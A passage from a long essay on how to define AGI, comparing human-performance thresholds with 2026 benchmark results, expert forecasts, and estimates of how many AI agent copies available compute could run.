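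This is awkward for anyone who defends the lower threshold but requires median performance at everything. If a definition that excludes ordinary people is wrong, so is one that ten in eleven people fail. In the same illustration, the typical person's weakest ability is at about the 14th percentile, and about 13% of people have at least one ability in roughly the bottom 2%. Nobody concludes that those people lack general intelligence. A definition consistent with this argument would let a machine be bad at a few things, as people are.

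The argument also doesn't rule out a lower threshold. It shows that an ordinary person's ability is enough for general intelligence, but not that it is necessary. *General intelligence* separates how widely a mind can learn from how well it performs, and allows for a mind that is weaker than ours overall but still learns a great variety of things.

### When the weakest ability catches up

Machines are uneven too, and their strengths and weaknesses are further apart than most people's. Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* in early 2026 that leading models knew more languages than any human and could finish coding tasks that take experts several hours. He also judged them worse than almost everyone at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam them. Models have improved a lot since then. Genewein and colleagues list a proof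 of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, among AI's recent results, but they still don't consider current models general enough to be AGI.

Long before these models existed, AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that if a machine has to be at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them.

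A more lopsided version of Clerk, the bookkeeping system, shows how this happens. This one has ten abilities. It plans at about the 2nd percentile, and its other nine abilities are exactly at the median. Each new version improves by half a standard deviation on everything. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Two of them separate the 2nd percentile from the median, and two more lead to the 98th percentile.)

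The fourth new version is the first to match an "ordinary person" at everything, because it is the first to plan as well as the median person. By then, its nine other abilities are at about the 98th percentile, a level hardly anyone reaches in all nine.

| Requirement | First version to meet it |
|---|---|
| Median on most abilities | The original |
| 90th percentile on most abilities | Third new version |
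| Median on all ten | Fourth |
| 90th percentile on all ten | Seventh |

In this example, changing "most" to "all" delays AGI by four versions, whichever percentile the definition uses. Raising the percentile from the 50th to the 90th delays it by three. People who argue only about the percentile therefore ignore a choice that can matter just as much.

Real progress won't be this even. Developers might concentrate on planning and leave the other abilities where they are. Current systems are already far above people at some things, and they would presumably keep those strengths as their weak spots improved, unless there is a trade-off and a model can get better at planning only by getting worse at writing. Goldfeder and his co-authors expect specialised systems to outperform general ones for a related reason, since a general system has to use some of its capacity on unrelated tasks. If such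 trade-offs are severe, a machine could reach the median on everything without being exceptional at anything.

AI Impacts also considered a looser meaning of "human-level", under which a machine competes with a person overall but has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. A microscope might qualify under this meaning, since a company may pay more for one than for a person, yet nobody thinks a microscope has human-level intelligence. But the stricter meaning can also miss what people care about. If machines gave slightly worse haircuts for much less money and replaced every hairdresser, they would fall short of the stricter meaning, but the hairdressers would still be out of work. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies.

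### The case for the best performer

Defenders of a higher threshold usually argue from how people have used the term "AGI". For years, people interested in the subject read that AGI would transform the economy or perhaps kill everyone. To do either, a system would probably have to do scientific research, invent things or run large organisations at a level most people can't reach. If a system as capable as an ordinary person counts as AGI, the term now covers systems that may do neither.

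Models can already do things most people can't, such as winning gold at the maths Olympiad. Todd doesn't find it very interesting that they beat people picked at random, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. This is a good reason to compare a machine with people who have the skill, but not with the best of them, since most firms that need an accountant hire a fairly ordinary one.

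The historical argument for the higher threshold is weaker than it sounds. Gubrud's original definition included machines that merely rival people, and Legg's early description was about what people can typically do. Much of the writing on danger used the word "superintelligence" instead, as in the title of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Defenders of the lower threshold can therefore reply that we already have a name for machines far beyond us, and that if AGI means the same thing, we have no name for machines at about our own level.

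This reply mostly works, but it doesn't cover one case. Superintelligence usually means something better than everyone, or better than whole organisations. A machine exactly as good as the best person in every field would not be superintelligent in that sense, but it could do the work of a leading scientist in every subject at once. Many people had that kind of machine in mind when they worried about AGI.

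There are other names for AI that matches or exceeds the best performers. Todd describes a scale from AI Futures, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. One level is a "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later on the scale, when the AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional. If the median bridge engineer scored 100 on some test and the best one scored 130, a superintelligence would need 190. These terms are unlikely to appear in headlines, but they are much clearer than "AGI".

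The remaining disagreement is partly about how the public will react. Todd thinks it's deflating to insist that AGI is already here, because people will see that life is much the same and decide that AGI was never a big deal. Others worry that if experts keep saying each new system "isn't AGI yet", the public may hear no warning until very late. Both are guesses about psychology, and perhaps neither effect is very large, since Todd also reports that only about 10% of the public knows what "AGI" stands for.

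A deeper problem with defining AGI by its consequences is that those consequences may not require generality. Todd thinks that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that this could greatly speed up progress. A narrow system might then change the world without meeting any other definition of AGI. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" avoids this problem by covering any AI that causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. But as Todd notes, the term doesn't help anyone tell in advance which systems will be transformative.

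### Learning a job or already knowing it

Most adults can't do most jobs, but they could learn many of them. In *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases his definition on this ability to learn. Dozens of experts have to work for years on a new system before an AI can drive a car, whereas a person can learn with a few hours of practice, using basically the same brain design people had 100,000 years ago. Byrnes would call a machine AGI when copies of a single design can learn by themselves to do everything in the economy.

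A long list of things that models can do often fails to persuade sceptics, because they want to know what happens when a model is given a job that isn't on the list.

A definition based on learning still needs a threshold for how good the machine must become and how much practice it gets. Byrnes sets the level very high. His AGIs could do things that took whole societies, such as inventing language and science from scratch. In his short 2024 FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he imagines an AI that founds a company as skilfully as the most competent remote-working chief executive on Earth and runs as millions of copies at ten cents an hour each. Critics complain that this standard requires genius.

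Byrnes reaches his conclusion by comparing a machine design with the human brain design, which has produced Einstein as well as everyone else. But Einstein was one of billions of people who differ from one another, while copies of one model all start out the same, so humanity's achievements don't show what a million copies of a typical person could achieve. If we keep Byrnes's point about learning but don't require genius, an AGI would be a machine that can reach the level of the median worker in any computer-based job, given the same training as that worker. This is close to Altman's idea of a co-worker who can learn to be a doctor, and it seems the best version of the lower threshold because it fits the reason we call ordinary people generally intelligent.

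### Two lines, or none

If both sides are partly right, we could set two thresholds. Legg now does this, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. To establish that a system has reached the lower threshold, Legg would test it on a large set of typical human tasks, then give teams of people full access to it and months to find anything it gets wrong.

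That test is harder than the word "minimal" suggests. If 95% of people could do each of a hundred everyday tasks, and failures were unrelated, only about one person in 170 could do all of them. In reality, people who fail one task are more likely to fail others, so more people would pass. But a team with months to search could try far more than a hundred tasks, which would lower the pass rate.

The Legg-Hutter score makes no reference to people, but it still depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. It gives more weight to tasks that a short computer program can describe, and the length of the program depends on the language. Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that human intelligence is a natural reference point for that choice, because we know that it is possible and how much it has changed the world.

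Majumdar thinks a human reference point can't support a theoretical definition. He argues that even with a fixed sample of people, the result would reflect the particular world they grew up in. People fail at large sums that any calculator can do, and they understand hints in conversation because they have spent their lives among other people. He is right to call "human-level" a sociological comparison, but such comparisons can still be useful, as the poverty line is to governments.

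Others want to give up the concept entirely. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, argues that AGI is undefinable because nobody can specify the "everything" it's supposed to do. This is a much bigger problem for definitions that require "everything" than for those that list their tasks. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things released, and says it refers to nothing real. The title of 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) gives a good answer, since a machine that can do most people's jobs would matter enormously even if psychologists decided that general intelligence doesn't exist.

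Goldfeder and his co-authors would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also do useful things that we can't. This definition still depends on a human standard, although they present it as a way to avoid one. We have to ask which humans the machine must exceed, and exceeding them at "anything important" is close to the top of any scale. Their more useful proposal is to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is close to Byrnes's view.

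Andrew Conner makes a better case against drawing any line, in correspondence that Milan published. He imagines somebody in the 19th century asking when machines would outperform people at mechanical tasks. Machines are now far better than people at digging holes, dishwashers do about as well as people and save time, and people still do most of the work of making clothes. The question has no sensible answer, and Conner expects the same to be true of AI. He still thinks it is meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, although we may not notice when this becomes true.

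### Better tools and the "median human"

Any human standard changes as people get better tools, and one reader of Todd's essay objects that this makes the comparison arbitrary. A definition can address this by specifying the time allowed and the tools people may use, as long as those tools exclude the system being tested, since otherwise a person could always match the system by submitting its answers.

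People also change the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* criticizes our habit of raising the bar for a human skill whenever AI reaches it. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and hardly anyone seemed to care. Wounded pride probably explains some of these changes, but others come from learning from evidence. Chess looked like a good test of general intelligence until people built programs that played brilliantly and could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to stop using it.

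Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to Altman's phrase "median human" on different grounds, calling the comparison "a bit offensive", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. The full headline of Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI’s Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023) mentions "replacing" the median human, which is surely part of what offends people. Ranking people by intelligence also has an ugly history. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors review criticism that intelligence tests are racist and ableist, for example because stereotypes affect how some groups score, and because the tests ignore how disabled people manage in their wider social lives.

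A median for each separate task doesn't rank anybody overall. Measuring the median speed at bookkeeping is no more insulting than measuring the median length of a commute, and the ten-ability calculation suggests that almost nobody is a "median human" across the board. A higher threshold is no kinder, since it implies that most people fall short of general intelligence. But the critics are right that choosing the tasks means deciding what to value, and careful testing can't remove that choice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that a definition that leaves out physical work treats mental work as more important.

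### Which disagreements are about facts?

If two people agree on everything a machine can do, what it costs and what happens when people use it, but still disagree about whether it's an AGI, they are arguing about words. The argument over whether humans are "general" is of this kind, since Hassabis and LeCun could agree about every task that Carlsen can and can't learn and still disagree about whether he is general. So is the argument over whether to call a machine that equals the best experts an AGI or a superintelligence. No experiment will settle such arguments, but they can still matter because contracts and laws use the words.

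Other disagreements would remain even if everybody stopped using the term "AGI". People disagree about how far a machine's weakest abilities will lag behind its strongest, and about how long machines will take to get from typical human performance to the best human performance. Researchers can answer these questions by testing machines over time.

The choice of threshold depends most on the factual question of whether changing the world takes exceptional minds. *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* raises the possibility that a few million ordinary artificial minds wouldn't help the world much, while a few dozen copies of the great mathematician John von Neumann would make a huge difference. A reader replied that speed, cheapness and coordination would make AGI "world-shakingly powerful" even if it were no smarter than he was. If he's right, the best argument for the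 higher threshold fails, because ordinary ability would be enough to produce the effects that its defenders care about.

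## Which thresholds have AI systems reached, and how far apart are the forecast dates?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later, NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived", his second such declaration of the year according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang has a financial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips, with 400,000 more to come (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

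Neither man named a threshold. Brockman came closest when he praised Astra for filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than any person could, which sounds like the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. But *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he also described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept, and a model can't be tested against either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

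That remark appears in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), along with two Australian replies to Brockman. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that Astra would fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. His threshold requires only human-level performance, but across every cognitive ability, so one such failure would be enough to miss it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubted that anyone could judge whether AGI had been reached without a stable definition, and asked which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than.

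ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to call Astra AGI even though it had just given the model its best result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which a set of puzzle games can't establish. AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found that nobody had tested Astra on many of them. It also noted that a stronger internal model had found the proof OpenAI published within days of Brockman's remarks, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, so the proof is evidence of OpenAI's progress and not of Astra's ability.

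### Ten tasks, three of them for prizewinners

The AI researcher Gary Marcus set the most demanding threshold. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also cited a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that a system able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had done any of them.

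Several of the ten tasks are updated versions of Marcus's 2022 tasks on films, novels, bug-free code and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Others are to learn to play almost any new video game within hours, and to write biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything. The last three are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help.

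Only seven of the ten tasks are below prize level, so a system has to do at least one prizewinner's task to score eight. No living person is likely to pass. Passing would be decent evidence of a machine's generality, but a failure doesn't show that the machine is worse than an ordinary person.

Marcus's count of zero also looks out of date. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That proof is one of the longest and most technical in mathematics, so the task of converting proofs looks close to done, although converting "arbitrary proofs" is a harder test than converting one very hard proof.

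### What the test scores compare Astra with

ARC-AGI-3 has the clearest human comparison of Astra's main tests. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them, without selecting people for skill at puzzles. For each level it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. A model's score on a level is

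(human actions / model's actions)²

and ARC Prize caps it at 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. As The Decoder explained at the launch, the square is there to punish models that try everything until something works.

In the set-up that preserved its reasoning, Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. This is a strong result against ordinary people, and probably stronger than "median human" suggests, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up. momom2, a critic of the test on an internet forum, points out that an environment qualifies if 2 people in 10 solve it. If only 2 in 10 finish a level, the median finisher outranks about 90% of the people who tried it.

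The human baseline has also changed. ARC Prize used to compare models with the second-best human player on each level, but later switched to the median player because a single lucky run could set the standard, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 16 and a model 20. The model scores 25% under the old rule and 64% under the new one. ARC Prize thus chose typical human performance as its standard, a choice also at issue in the dispute over AGI. The change can't explain most of the rise in scores, though, because a model that can't finish a level scores zero on it under either rule.

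In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long sessions. OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up before Astra existed. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but did badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the two settings switched on, Sol finished all six levels.

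Newer models show the same gap. The standard scores for the later models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
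| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which at least treats all companies alike. Bauschard disagrees because people rely on notebooks and software too, so it isn't obvious to him why a machine should have to do without them. He seems right about what the product can do. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that takes this memory away from the model puts it at a disadvantage. The standard score is still useful because it shows how much of the result depends on the surrounding software.

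Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. Astra's run therefore doesn't meet a standard such as HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than humans as well as better.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares most of Astra's other scores with those of rival models, not with human scores.

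**FrontierMath Tier 4** is the hardest set of research-level mathematics problems in a collection from Epoch AI, a research group. Astra scored 97.6%. Most of the scores in OpenAI's table are consistent with a set of 41 problems, which would mean that Astra missed one. No group of people has a published score on this tier, but in a 2025 contest that Epoch AI held on an easier selection, teams of mathematicians and strong students averaged 19% in a few hours. Hardly anyone could get near Astra's result, because no mathematician knows enough of the subject.

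Zapier, a company that connects business applications, made **AutomationBench** to test office workflows that run across several of them. Astra scored 41.4%, a record according to a post republished by eChai Ventures. The post lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.8%, but OpenAI's table lists it at 18.1%, so the size of Astra's improvement over it depends on which figure you use.

Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks for agents working at a computer. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the ability to operate a desktop computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

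Astra's 41.4% pass rate on AutomationBench doesn't show whether it is better or worse than an office worker, because a pass rate isn't a percentile. Astra is far below the threshold for Competent AGI on this kind of work if the median office worker would complete 90% of the tasks, but above it if the median worker would complete 35%. The tasks are fiddly enough that either is imaginable. OpenAI has a test, GDPval, that compares models directly with professionals, but EconoTimes (2026) noted that it published no result for Astra. The omission is odd because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at work.

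### Which thresholds have systems passed?

Models passed the loosest threshold, breadth without any required level, in 2023. Nobody disputes that today's models are broader still.

The next threshold is the median adult on *most* cognitive tasks, and the leading models have probably passed it, at least for work done in text. The median adult can't program, prove theorems, draft a contract or read a second alphabet. Genewein and colleagues disagree because they don't think current models are general enough. Todd's list of things that models did worse than almost everyone in early 2026 is a good source of possible counterexamples, but part of it was out of date within months. He complained that models were worse than children at Pokémon, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten one of the Pokémon games. He also said that they failed at simple web navigation, which is now one of Astra's strengths.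 His other examples have held up better, particularly managing tasks that take more than a few days and learning from experience over a long period.

Those two weaknesses are enough to fail any definition that requires *every* ability. *A Definition of AGI* requires full marks for storing new memories, and GPT-5 got zero. Astra can keep notes across long coding sessions and search its old conversations, which helps a lot, but a person who has worked somewhere for a year has more than notes to draw on. Astra has no official score under that definition. It has none under Burnell and colleagues' definition either, because good tests are lacking.

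Whether models have reached Competent AGI, meaning the median performance of people who have the skill, depends heavily on the subject. They are far above that median in mathematics and contest programming. The evidence above doesn't settle whether they reach it in office work that involves several applications. Todd said in spring that they did not, and the safest conclusion now is that it has not been shown. The same applies to the threshold in OpenAI's charter, which also requires systems to be highly autonomous.

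Ngo's t-AGI, which compares AI systems with experts given a set amount of time, gives a more informative answer. Leading models beat most experts in many subjects when the questions have checkable answers and the experts get an hour, but there isn't much evidence that they do when the experts get a month. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, before its release. METR found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results a computer can verify. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain about this. Marcus had guessed that Astra, too, would be best where answers are easy to check.

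AI systems have clearly not reached HLMI, if only because it includes physical tasks. They have not reached general superintelligence either, although some of their mathematical results now go beyond what any person had achieved.

Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). That is about right, and "jagged" describes the uneven abilities at the center of the debate. Only a few companies have models this good. Some models that other developers released in October and November still scored under 10% on ARC-AGI-3.

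ARC Prize is preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas rather than just apply known ones. Most people rarely do this, so the test may well raise the standard from ordinary human performance towards exceptional human performance.

### How the definition moves the date

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in autumn 2023, provides evidence that the wording of the question matters. Some respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

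| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

The median forecast for full automation of occupations is 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the two are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Perhaps respondents who read "occupation" pictured a particular nurse or judge and thought of everything that could go wrong, while those who read "task" thought of benchmarks.

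Between the 2022 survey and the one a year later, one median moved from 2060 to 2047 and the other from 2164 to 2116. All these forecasts are about three years older than the models in this section, and they are now mainly useful for showing how unstable such dates are.

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, tries to avoid this vagueness in two long-running questions by listing tests. The weaker one requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, high scores in dozens of academic subjects, solutions to difficult programming problems, and the assembly of a complicated model car from its instructions.

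Each list compares systems with several groups of people. The entrance exam compares them with teenagers, the academic subjects are closer to expert level, and many patient adults could build the car. A system could be superhuman at everything done on a screen and still not meet the stronger question's criteria because it lacked capable robotic hands. At the end of 2024, the forecasters' median date for meeting those criteria was about 2031, whereas in 2020 it had been about 50 years away.

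Questions that rely on lists like these can also stay open simply because nobody has run one of the tests. The Turing test in the weaker question is modelled on the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that hasn't taken place since 2019.

More recent forecasts are much closer together, even when their thresholds differ. Shane Legg gives a 50% chance of his "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expects full AGI some years later. Hassabis, who requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, said in early 2026 that it could arrive in five years. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and thinks continued growth in AI companies' revenue would point to AI that can do a wide range of jobs by 2030.

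Two of these three people work at Google DeepMind, and Todd writes about AI for a living, so they aren't a representative sample. Broader groups are more cautious. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry. The experts considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, where the rapid scenario resembles what the heads of AI companies predict. On average, they expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. They answered before any system had solved ARC-AGI-3 or most of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and a panel might answer differently today.

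### From ordinary to best

The longer machines take to get from ordinary to exceptional human performance, the more the choice between those standards should affect these dates. AI Impacts has studied this transition in several fields, and the time it took varies widely among the old cases.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating everyone, and Go programs took more than 30. Even starting from the median tournament player, progress in chess was slow. Mac Hack VI played at roughly that level in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion 30 years later. But programs that sorted photographs into a thousand categories took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

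Progress in mathematics has been more like progress in image recognition. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a set of school competition problems and tested a few people on them. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best models of the time scored about 7%. Google's Minerva passed the student in June 2022 with 50%, and models had passed the medallist's score by late 2024. Going from the medallist's level to that of the best mathematicians in history took about two more years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The proof isn't a clean measure of AI performance because a person was involved, but it came less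 than five years after Minerva passed the student's score.

In contest programming, AI systems went from the level of the median competitor to beyond the best more quickly, in about three and a half years. DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked near the middle of human competitors on the website Codeforces in February 2022. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11.

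Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. By July the record was 7.8%. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% by solving five environments that no earlier model had solved. Astra passed the median player in September. The score is capped at the human baseline, so it doesn't measure how close Astra is to the best player.

If a gap of three or four years is now typical, two forecasters who disagree only about whether AGI means the 50th or the 99th percentile should give dates within a few years of each other. The forecast dates for "every task" and "every occupation" are 69 years apart. Requirements such as doing all tasks, doing manual work or costing less than a person could easily affect the date more than the percentile does.

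There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Chess programs improved mainly because computers got faster and programmers refined the search methods, and the slow pace may have been specific to that approach. The human range is also wider in some skills than in others, so getting from a typical manager to a superb one might be a small step or most of the distance.

The other reason is that the fast cases can all be marked quickly and automatically. A developer can have a model attempt millions of programming problems, test the programs it writes, and train it on the ones that pass. Nobody can do that with a two-year construction project. We can't yet estimate the interval for such work, because we'd first need to know when a model reached the median, and nobody has measured the median for most jobs.

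## How could many agents of average ability be productive?

Suppose that Clerk, the bookkeeping system, learns to plan and now does every part of an office job about as well as the median office worker. It is then an average-ability agent, meaning that it matches the median person in its comparison group and is far below the best. One copy would be about as useful to a firm as one ordinary employee. But the firm might also be able to start ten thousand copies on Monday and switch them off on Friday, which no employer has ever been able to do with human workers. How much that is worth depends on what the copies cost and how they fail.

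### What copying changes

Copies need no schooling of their own, as Gubrud noted in 1997, so a developer can spread the cost of training over all of them. If training Clerk cost $1 billion, the training cost per copy would be $1,000 with a million copies running and $100 with ten million. Each extra copy adds only the cost of the compute it runs on.

The copies can also work nonstop. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that never stops works the hours of 4.2 employees. Genewein and colleagues list other advantages of digital intelligence that grow with more compute. More compute can speed up a system's reasoning or let it follow more lines of thought at once. Its owner can pause it for any length of time and can copy its memory along with its program. A firm could spend three months teaching one Clerk its clients' habits and then copy the trained Clerk.

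Copies can also pool their experience by sharing records of what each has done. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching another's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make good ones. Current models are also bad at learning from long experience, so for now this advantage is smaller than it sounds. Copying also preserves faults. If the firm copied a Clerk that books lunches as travel, all ten thousand copies will make the same mistake.

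Many copies of a model can run on the same computer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. To write one token (a word or a piece of a word), the chips have to fetch 500 gigabytes of weights (the numbers the model learned in training) from memory, but one fetch serves every copy on the rack. In an idealised calculation for short requests, one copy on its own takes about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens, while 869 copies running together take about 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens each. The rack therefore produces 869 times as much text in about one and a half times as long. Beyond that number of copies, the processors have no idle time left and each additional copy slows down the others, so the operator has to choose between running more copies and running them faster.

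### How many copies can a stock of compute run?

The simplest way to estimate how many copies could run at once is to divide the number of tokens that the chips can produce each second by the number that each copy needs. Epoch AI estimated total token output for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that users want at least 35 tokens a second. The last column shows the result of the division.

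| Text each copy must keep in view | Total output per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million |

All three rows use the same chips and model. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40, largely because the chips must also fetch a record of everything each copy has read, and copies working on different jobs can't share that record. Chatbots answering short questions belong in the top row, and agents halfway through a long job belong in the bottom one.

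Converting copies into workers is harder. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tried this in 2025 for GPT-5, which produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and the answer depended heavily on the conversion method. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's daily output equals that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a programmer an hour. At that rate, the same output does the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. A third method divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the brain's, which gives about 100,000 workers.

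Epoch AI combined the estimates from the first two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The method based on software tasks seems the most sensible because it counts finished work, although the exchange rate for a bookkeeper could be quite different from the rate for a programmer.

In the newest count, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) look further ahead. They start from projected shipments of memory chips for 2025 to 2027, because the supply of these chips limits how many AI processors manufacturers can make. They work out how many processors the shipments would support and multiply by the number of agents each processor can run. Running nonstop on today's most capable models, the agents would supply the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 4.2 times the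 hours of a full-time employee, so there would be about 33 million to 167 million agents. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would supply the hours of 8 billion employees.

Even the lowest of these figures is larger than the estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. But the figures measure hours rather than output, and Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

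They are also unsure whether anyone will want this much labour. If only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at today's prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. At recent growth rates, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. In May, Epoch AI had instead worried about a shortage, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li has since found somewhat faster growth than that in the capacity to run agents, although raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. It is unclear whether there will be too few agents in 2028 or too many.

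### Why do estimates of falling costs differ?

Genewein and colleagues get their figure of at least fourfold a year by multiplying two trends. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods cut the computing needed for a fixed job by a factor of about three. The product is 4.5, which they round down. The first trend matches Epoch AI's (2026) finding that chips have improved by 49% a year since 2023. If the cost fell fourfold each year, work that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

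Prices have fallen much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

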